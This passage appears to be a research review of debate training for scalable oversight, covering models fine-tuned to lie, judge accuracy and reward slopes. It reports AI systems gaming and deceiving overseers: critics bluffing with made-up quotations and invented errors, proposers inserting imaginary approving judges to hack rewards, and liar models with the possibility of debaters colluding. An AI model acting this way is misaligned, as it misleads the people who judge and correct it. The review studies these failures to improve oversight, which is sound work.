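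The lie rate could mislead researchers during debate training. If the model forgets the truth about some questions, its false answers to them count as errors instead of lies, so the lie rate falls even though the answers haven't changed. Researchers should therefore repeat the neutral questions throughout training and report the total share of false answers alongside the lie rate.

Lie detectors can't yet replace these questions. Cooney and colleagues tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, first on models prompted to lie and then on their trained liars. The balanced accuracy of an established probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own new probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the liar's written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an easier task, because the researchers had kept only training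 examples in which that reasoning showed what the liar believed.

### Lies that give themselves away

Models with honesty training often make poor liars because they admit or hint that their assigned answer is wrong, which Khan and colleagues called a self-defeating argument. For example, a debater defending the claim that 91 is prime might write that it has no factors "apart from 7 and 13". The judge can then reject the answer without any help from the critic, so tests with such debaters make lies look weaker than they are. Self-defeating arguments would also distort debate training. The liar could increase its reward most easily by avoiding these slips, and its lie success rate would then rise even against a good critic.

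Asking a model to reason from a mistake can work better than telling it to stick to its side, which may not be enough. The model first names an error that could lead to the wrong answer, then writes the whole solution as a confident student who made that error would.

Two debaters with honesty training may also drift towards the same view in different words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) added a rule to prevent this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For example, a debater defending a false claim about US policy on supersonic aircraft also had to argue consistently as if such aircraft had never existed.

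Even without obvious slips, a model can be bad at lying. In Fleming's small replication, an adviser arguing for the right answer raised the judge's score from 16 of 40 to 39, while one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it only to 13. That three-question drop could easily be chance, so the lies may have had no effect.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* set an honest debater against a dishonest one, both copies of Llama 3.3 70B, on questions about invented worlds. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of these worlds. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates before a judge of the same size, and 18.6% before a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters. When the judges could check one or two claims with another model, these win rates rose to as much as 9.4% and 26.1%, respectively. Sometimes a judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and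 then trusted the rest of its argument. In other cases, the checking model wrongly rejected an honest claim.

These low win rates are encouraging for debate, but the dishonest debater was an ordinary model instructed to argue for the wrong answer. The write-up raises the possibility that a 70B model is too small to construct arguments that are convincing but subtly wrong. A liar model should win more often than this before anyone uses it to test debate training, because otherwise its lies would lose even without the training.

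Researchers also need to check that the lying fine-tuning hasn't damaged the model's general ability, because a later rise in correct answers could otherwise come from relearning lost skills. Dalmiere and colleagues chose their training settings by having another model label the outputs as coherent or gibberish, which would catch only severe damage. A better check would test the debater before and after the lying fine-tuning, on neutral questions that require the same skills as the debates.

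### Side effects of training on falsehoods

Fine-tuning a model on falsehoods can change much more than its answers to the training questions. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong advice in fields such as car maintenance. Both kinds of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. This complicates building a liar model, because convincing lies are more like subtle errors.

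*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that adding 1–5% bad examples to otherwise clean data was enough to cause substantial dishonesty, including in fields the bad examples didn't cover. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) tested similar mixtures, adding bad medical answers to ordinary instruction data, and measured the change in honesty with the MASK benchmark.

The damage to honesty can also be smaller than the damage to other behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, while its honesty score on MASK fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the fine-tuned model's activations along an honesty-related direction extracted from the original model then raised the score to 79.4%, higher than before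 fine-tuning. This suggests that the model still represented honesty in much the same way, and that debate training might only need to restore an existing behaviour.

These side effects make a fall in the lie rate harder to interpret. The judge may have rewarded honest answers, or the additional training may have undone a broad change that had little to do with debate. In the GPT-4o study, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. If lying is as easy to suppress, almost any further training on harmless text might stop it, so an experiment needs control models that receive comparable training without the debate reward. Vaugrante and colleagues also found that their deceptive models produced hate speech and other toxic content. A judge that gives low scores to such content could penalise a liar without detecting its lies.

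### How often truth wins

Most evidence on whether truth wins debates comes from debaters that were not trained on the verdicts. In the simplest experiments, one debater defends a true answer and the other a false one, and researchers count how often each wins. However, the debater defending the false answer may believe it.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs before having them debate. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions, five times each, and repeated them in different words. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

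But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing which matched the debater's beliefs, it usually rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. The judge also chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing and in whatever order. If the debaters usually believed that side too, they would have won more often with their own beliefs even if sincerity had given them no advantage. The study is therefore only modest evidence that lying is hard.

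It also found that when a model learned that the judge probably disagreed with it, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own. In debates where the proposer chooses its answer, the proposer may therefore start debate training already inclined to argue for what the judge believes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles. In debate, a proposer solved the problem, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Judges were scored with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

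The critic helped in three of five debater-judge pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added almost nothing.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% with a critic present. A June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics setting and describes a minimum level of judge ability below which debate doesn't help.

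Nobody in these experiments had to argue for something they believed was false, so the judges were mostly catching errors, not lies. In the comments under the post, the researchers agreed with a commenter that their format isn't adversarial. Their first condition still matters for liar models. If the critic shares the liar's weights, fine-tuning it to lie may have made it worse at identifying wrong answers, and it may no longer have a knowledge advantage over the judge.

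The judge's own beliefs matter too. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Across all judges, 41.3% chose the true claim before reading a debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. An adviser with no opponent produced no improvement.

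The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### The first reward for honesty

These win rates determine how strongly debate training would favour honesty at its first step. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the true side wins a share a of debates. A proposer then earns a on average for a true answer and 1 − a for a lie, so the advantage of honesty is 2a − 1. If the model has only these two kinds of answer and is honest with probability p, the slope for the honest logit is

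p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

Debates with assigned sides provide estimates of a:

| Source of the debates | Judge | Debates won by the false side | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | +0.96 |
| *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* | Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | +0.63 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.2 | 9.6% | +0.81 |
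| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.1% | +0.58 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | 42.4% | +0.15 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Gemma 3 4B | 52.5% | −0.05 |

For a liar that is honest 1% of the time, the slope would be about 0.0080 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 0.0015 with the human judges. Both would reward honesty, but training would initially increase it about five times more slowly with the human judges. With Gemma, the slope is slightly negative, so the first update would make lying more common. Brown and colleagues set a similar quantity by hand for a critic. If the judge catches a lie with probability c, a critic that accepts the lie gets an average reward of 1 − c.

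The table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from debate. GPT-5.2 already chose the true claim in most cases before reading the debate, so debate added only about 0.11 to honesty's advantage. The human judges initially favoured the false side, so without debate the advantage would have been −0.17, a reward for lying. Debate turned this into a small reward for honesty. A confidence-weighted vote among groups of human judges chose the true claim 65.3% of the time after debate, which would double honesty's advantage with human judges to about 0.31.

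Even if the reward favors honesty on average, it can favor lying on some topics. When Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, to hold true general beliefs, it chose the true claim after 93% of debates. When they prompted it to hold false ones, it chose the true claim after only 8%, down from 13% before debate. On a topic where the judge is this mistaken, the advantage of honesty would be −0.84, and debate training would reward a liar for continuing to lie.

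A liar model would probably do better than the false side in the table, since those debaters were ordinary models defending an assigned answer. If the liar also plays the critic, the advantage of honesty could shrink for two reasons. The critic would be trained to argue convincingly for falsehoods, which it could do against honest answers, and it would have little practice at defending the truth when it had to rebut lies. An honest opponent with separate weights would avoid the second problem, but it would have to be good enough to expose lies the judge would miss alone.

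## Debate training of models that were not fine-tuned to lie

Debate training changes even models that were not trained to lie. In the same run, it can teach a proposer to solve more problems and a critic to bluff. A model trained to lie would probably change in some of the same ways, so researchers need to know what these changes look like before concluding that the reward made such a model honest.

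### Early experiments with assigned sides

The first experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, versions of Claude 2 argued over questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. One model wrote an argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument, and reinforcement learning rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred. The debaters became more convincing. The judge's accuracy also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also being trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy wasn't strongly related to the debaters' strength. The judge was less accurate when the stronger debater was defending the wrong answer. An honest opponent might therefore lose to a liar model just because it argues less well.

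In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used preference training on Llama 3 8B, comparing speeches that defended the same answer. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, did not change during this training. After it, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. They also trained a lone adviser, which defended an assigned answer with no opponent. The judge sided with the adviser in 36% of cases before preference training and 50% after it, but was no better at finding the right answer.

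The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training. The adviser became repetitive, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. For the advisers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

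This is some evidence that an opponent discourages judge hacking, but rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read speeches by two advisers who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% of the time in real debates, so most of the benefit apparently came from reading both sides. Both experiments assigned sides, so neither could show whether a debater would abandon a false answer.

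### A run that barely changed the model

Training can also leave a model almost unchanged. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the unsuccessful test of prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, played the two roles and debated answers to questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final subclaim. Training lasted up to 100 rounds and updated the estimator every round, but it updated the prover only every fifth round and penalized it for drifting from its starting policy.

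The prover hardly drifted from its starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two stayed almost flat, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can favour honesty in theory without being learnable by gradient-based training, and they consider the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The prover often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, the checkers' verdicts were noisy, and limited computing power kept the debates shallow. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. If the players can't make sensible moves, we can't learn much about the game's incentives from the experiment.

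Researchers who find that a liar model still lies after debate training should therefore check first that the training changed the policy at all.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained the model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter of their two formats, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied again. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and another with ground-truth reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the known correct one.

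All the proposers answered more held-out questions correctly as training went on. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than ground-truth reward. When Qwen itself was the judge, the four methods did about equally well. The Qwen judge could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly, so a critic could add little. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at classifying solutions.

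Meanwhile, in the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, calling it incomplete, for example, or far short of a proof. It often agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly and less severely.

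Wells and colleagues compared the methods using a single random seed. They also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for the proposer without a critic, and they call the results an illustration. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from Qwen learning to write shorter solutions.

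### How bad verdicts can still reward good answers

It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving when it learned only from verdicts that were getting worse. But its reward gradient depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, and this difference can survive a large fall in the judge's accuracy. If the proposer is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a₁ and wrong ones with probability a₀, the slope given earlier for honest answers becomes, for right answers,

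p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀).

The table uses invented numbers for a proposer that is right 80% of the time:

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often concedes | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.20 |
| Attacks everything | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Wins almost always | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 21% | 0.98 |

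When the critic starts attacking everything, the judge becomes much less accurate, but training still pushes the proposer towards right answers at four-fifths of the earlier rate. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward only with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem, so a critic that lowers all of those rewards equally does not affect the proposer's training.

The critic gains 0.38 by switching to constant attacks, and 0.32 of this comes from correct answers that the judge now rejects. The critic has mostly learned to mislead the judge. The third row shows a more extreme case, in which the judge rejects nearly everything. Right answers then earn hardly any more than wrong ones, so the proposer has almost nothing to learn from.

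The critic's incentive to mislead also grows as the proposer improves. If the proposer's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so does the share of debates in which the critic has to attack a correct solution. The critic can win those debates only if the judge errs. A run that succeeds in improving its proposer will therefore train its critic mostly on debates that an honest critic would lose.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

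Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested a similar form of debate with more capable models and harder problems. The debaters shared the weights of a supervised fine-tuned model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

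Each player reasoned in private and then wrote a response for the judge to see. The judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write passages in which an imaginary critic or judge approved of the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

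In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. A colleague knows only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128, and its solution included remarks from an imaginary critic who couldn't find any flaws. The real judge accepted the solution. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

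With a critic, the proposer didn't develop this behaviour, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak was also somewhat higher:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% |

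Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and ground-truth reward. The difference of 2 percentage points is small, and the paper acknowledges that its statistical test is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the stability, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

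They measure judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the shares of cases in which the judge accepts and rejects a right answer, and FP and TN are the same shares for wrong answers. In the example with two kinds of answer, the numerator equals p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), which is the proposer's slope. If the coefficient reaches zero, the reward no longer favours right answers. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

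Slower training may explain part of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. Still, the imaginary judges were absent even late in training, so the critic probably did more than delay them.

Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might go through cycles in which honest players forget how to expose lies. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%, and there were no clear cycles.

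They also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on many problems. If so, a lying model that learns a trick for defending one lie could soon use it to defend others. A model that stops lying on some problems might just as easily stop on others, since that doesn't require any new mathematics, but this experiment couldn't test that.

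This proposer was never trained to lie, yet it rose from slightly under 67% to a peak of 74.7%. A liar model could therefore improve by about eight points in the same training just by getting better at mathematics.

### Critics that hack the judge

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary experiments without one, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This resembles the third row of the invented example, in which the judge rejects nearly everything.

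They responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for going over. Accuracy was stable at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the trainer restricts the players. A drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

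The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. A different prompt, which told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour.

Many of the critic's attacks were still useful. In one debate, the proposer had calculated a minimum from a value that the variables could never reach, and the critic explained this in fewer than 100 words. In another, the solution was correct, but the critic invented a contradiction in how it handled a zero term. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the attack.

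Bluffing worked better when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and kept its written verdicts below 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution or false claims that the proposer had misread the problem. Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised the weaker judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved without a rebuttal. The proposer had the last word in this format, whereas the critic had it in the longer format used by Wells and colleagues. The proposer's rebuttals included mathematics, but also accusations and text in capital letters.

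Some of the critic's false attacks are probably lies rather than errors. When Kenton and colleagues separately trained a critic on the true answers to classify solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well. The model can therefore recognise many correct solutions, although nobody asked the debating critic neutrally whether it believed its own objections. The researchers also tried to train an honest critic by using the true answers to reward it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. This critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

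Kenton and colleagues would accept a dishonest critic as long as training makes the proposer more correct and better aligned, because after training they would use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

This is a reasonable position if the two roles stay separate. But this experiment used the same weights for both, so the model learned to solve problems correctly as the proposer and to bluff as the critic. We can't tell from final-answer accuracy in mathematics whether the bluffing carries over to other situations. This would be a serious gap in the evidence for a liar model, which might stop lying in one role but still lie in another.

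Freezing the critic would avoid teaching it to bluff, but when Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the results were no better than without a critic. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In other work they cite, however, which selected the best of several critiques instead of using reinforcement learning, having a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little.

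### Players told to mislead

To test prompted lying, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to solve the problem in private, plan one subtle error that would change the final answer, and present the wrong solution as if it were sincere.

At first the proposer was bad at this. It made unexplained leaps, and sometimes gave itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". One problem was to find the smallest whole number n such that n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. The proposer tried a method that failed in every case it checked, then answered 1024 without deriving it. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and the judge rejected the answer.

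Later in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. It started with much lower accuracy than a proposer with ordinary instructions but reached about the same peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

But the proposer also recovered when it had no opponent. The judge's reward alone was enough to make it drop the instruction to lie, so the experiment doesn't show that a liar needs a critic to become more truthful. The critic made more difference later. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer became more accurate over about the first 20% of training as it learned to disregard the instruction. It then began to hack the judge, learning to deceive it for reward. Debate gave better protection against this second stage.

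In another run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. Early on it was vague, missed obvious errors and sometimes conceded to flawed mathematics. By the end it was still inventing arithmetic mistakes, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer nevertheless became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

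The reward explains why the proposer dropped its instruction to lie while the critic kept much of its own. A proposer that gives wrong answers on purpose loses reward if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A critic that attacks right answers gains reward if the judge believes the attack. The critic loses reward only by following the other half of its instruction, to defend wrong answers, which applies less often as the proposer improves. The reward pushed the proposer away from an instruction to lie, just as it had pushed the ordinary critic away from an instruction to be honest.

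Kenton and colleagues regard prompting a model to lie as a mild test. Their prompt may have made it even milder, because it told the proposer to find the right answer before writing a wrong one. To become honest, the proposer only had to write down the answer it had already found. A model fine-tuned to lie might rarely write down the right answer, or might no longer work it out.

Using a liar as its own critic also creates a problem. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They therefore assume that training begins before a model is misaligned enough to collude. A liar model that also plays the critic could break this assumption without planning any collusion, because its fine-tuning has taught it to support false answers.

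## Debate training of models fine-tuned to lie

Two experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues come closest to testing whether debate training undoes dishonesty fine-tuned into a model. In one, a model fine-tuned to lie debated a copy of itself and soon answered correctly again. In the other, the liar's weights were frozen, and a critic that tended to accept its false health claims slowly learned to reject them. Both results suggest that training can reverse such habits. They are much weaker evidence about debate itself, because neither experiment trained a liar against an honest opponent.

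### A liar debating its own copy

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, the model that Wells and colleagues had trained on competition mathematics, to lie by reasoning convincingly to a wrong answer on every question in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Its accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance level for questions with four options.

Two copies of the model with the same weights then debated these questions. The critic attacked the proposer's answer and also gave its own. In longer debates, both read the exchange so far and answered again, and either could switch answers or agree with the other. The judge was either a rule that checked the answers against the known correct ones or a Qwen3 model of one of several sizes. The debaters' rewards were zero-sum. Training ran for 256 steps of 128 debates each, or about 33,000 in total.

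Brown and colleagues tried three mixes of training questions, with health questions making up about 14% of one, half of another and none of the third. Accuracy on held-out questions rose quickly towards the original model's level on both health and other topics, and the curves for the three mixes coincided. Even the model that debated no health questions in training recovered almost completely on health. But when the debaters had a standing instruction to keep failing on one topic, improvement on other topics did not carry over to that topic.

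Debates about other subjects can't have taught the model much medicine, so its recovery on health questions means it must have kept most of its medical knowledge while it was giving wrong answers. Many of those answers therefore look more like lies than errors, although Brown and colleagues don't report asking this model the same questions neutrally. The fine-tuning also seems to have created one general habit of answering wrongly, which training on some topics could remove from all of them.

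But the fine-tuned model was not a very thorough liar. It scored 25%, while a model that could identify the right answer and always avoided it would score close to 0%. If the fine-tuned model's chance of answering correctly was about the same on every question, the proposer would have started with the right answer in about 32 of the 128 debates in the first batch. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time would have done so in about one. With the same judge, the slope p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀) would be about 19 times as steep at 25% as at 1%, so a model that almost never gives the right answer might recover much more slowly, or not at all.

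### What the critic contributed

The evidence suggests that accuracy recovered mostly because the judge preferred right answers, rather than because the critic exposed false ones.

The proposer's accuracy also recovered without a critic. Brown and colleagues compared debates of different lengths with a version in which the proposer answered alone. Accuracy recovered in every version, though slightly less in longer debates. These runs included a standing instruction to fail on health questions, so I use only the results on other topics, where the instruction did not apply. Even so, they are only indirect evidence about the runs without the instruction.

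The choice of judge also made little difference to recovery. The rule-based judge bases reward on the correct answer, so no argument can change its verdict. The model judges had about the same effect, so they probably recognised most of the right answers by themselves. The critic was another copy of the liar and started near chance, so at first it probably lacked the advantage over the judge that made critics useful in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

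Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they prompted a proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer stopped following the instruction whether or not it had an opponent. The two studies suggest that a judge who can usually recognise the right answer is enough to make a model stop giving wrong ones. However, debate is meant for questions on which the judge can't recognise the right answer without help.

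### A critic that let lies pass

In the other experiment, Brown and colleagues trained only the critic. A frozen liar model gave false answers to a random half of the MMLU questions and true answers to the rest. The critic, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to agree with each answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned this critic to defer to the liar on health questions, using responses it had written when prompted to be uncritical of health claims. It remained a capable critic on other topics. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so when it agreed with the liar's false answer, it could usually have recognized that the answer was false.

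The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. It couldn't succeed by rejecting everything, because half of the answers were true. At the start it caught 8% of the false health answers, while the same model without the fine-tuning caught 56%. With a perfect judge, it reached about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still improving. A control trained in the same way but without the deference fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% long before.

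The last three evaluations, spaced two passes apart in a run of 20 passes through the training data, gave 58%, 64% and 74%. The critic therefore needed about four-fifths of its training to get back to where the ordinary model had started. The recovery was clearly slow, but its exact end point is uncertain because these percentages are based on only about 54 questions. The 95% interval around the final figure runs from roughly 61% to 84%, and the rise from 58% to 74% amounts to about nine questions.

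Recovery might have been even slower with a more common training method, in which the critic learns nothing from a group of verdicts that all earn the same reward. A critic that catches 8% of lies would get all eight verdicts wrong in about half of its groups of eight. Brown and colleagues chose a variant in which the critic still learns from those groups.

The experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that lying is easy to undo and deferring to a liar is hard. The critic was a smaller model, its habit covered one topic instead of all topics, and the training methods were different.

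### Weaker judges and slower recovery

Brown and colleagues repeated the critic experiment with judges that sometimes rewarded the critic for accepting a false health answer. A judge of strength c withheld this reward with probability c, so a perfect judge has strength 1. The weaker the judge, the further the fine-tuned critic finished behind a control trained with the same judge.

Simple arithmetic predicts a slowdown. Rejecting a lie always earns 1 and accepting it earns 1 − c on average, so the advantage of rejecting it is c. If the critic catches lies with probability p, the slope for rejecting them is p(1 − p)c:

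| Judge strength, c | Average reward for accepting a lie | Slope for the fine-tuned critic (p = 0.08) | Slope for the control (p = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

With a perfect judge, the fine-tuned critic starts learning to reject lies no faster than the control does with a judge of strength 0.3. The effects of the starting policy and the judge multiply. Real training methods often rescale rewards, so the slopes are only a rough guide to speed. But a correct verdict earns the most reward with every judge in the table, so a weaker judge should delay recovery without changing what the critic eventually learns.

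Weaker judges also made the reward noisier, because a random draw decided whether the critic was penalised for accepting a lie. The variance of this reward is c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty slowed recovery more than the noise did, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. In unfinished follow-up work, they replaced the random draws with a fixed set of inputs that the judge never penalises, and recovery was still delayed.

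Brown and colleagues also trained the critic with two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Both worked about as well as artificial judges that caught the same share of lies, or slightly worse. Any shortfall may arise because a language model tends to make the same mistakes on the same questions, though they did not test this. Such a judge may reward the critic every time it accepts a particular lie, whereas a judge that errs at random will eventually penalise it for doing so.

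Even the weaker judges rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, including agreement with a true answer. In ordinary debate training, a critic that agrees with a true answer usually loses. The critic experiment is therefore better evidence about how fast a model can relearn to reject lies than about whether debate would teach it to reject them.

### Easy questions and the lies that remain

In the self-play experiment, Brown and colleagues measured how often the debaters' final answers were correct, which doesn't measure how often the judge accepted false ones. The model fine-tuned to lie had learned to give convincing reasons for wrong answers, and nobody has reported whether those reasons became more convincing as the wrong answers became rarer.

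A model's lie success rate can rise without the model becoming a better liar. Suppose a model lies on 100 questions. The judge always rejects the lie on 50 of them and accepts it 40% of the time on the other 50, so the lie success rate is 20%. If training removes only the lies that always fail, the rate doubles to 40%, although no lie has become more persuasive. To find out whether the model had become a better liar, researchers would have to compare how often the judge accepts its lies on the same questions before and after training.

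The questions were also easy for the models. The original Qwen3-30B could answer most of them, and the critic experiment excluded any that the critic couldn't answer. To become honest, the models needed only to use what they already knew. On a hard problem, a model that stops lying still has to find the answer, and its honest attempts may fail.

This can change which behaviour the reward favours. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the judge accepted 80% of honest answers, which were all correct, and 50% of skilled lies. Suppose instead that the model's honest attempts are right only 40% of the time, and that the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, compared with 0.5 for a skilled lie. The reward now favours skilled lies over honest attempts, even though the judge still accepts right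 answers more often than skilled lies. Experiments on questions that the model can already answer would not reveal this problem.

### No honest opponent with separate weights

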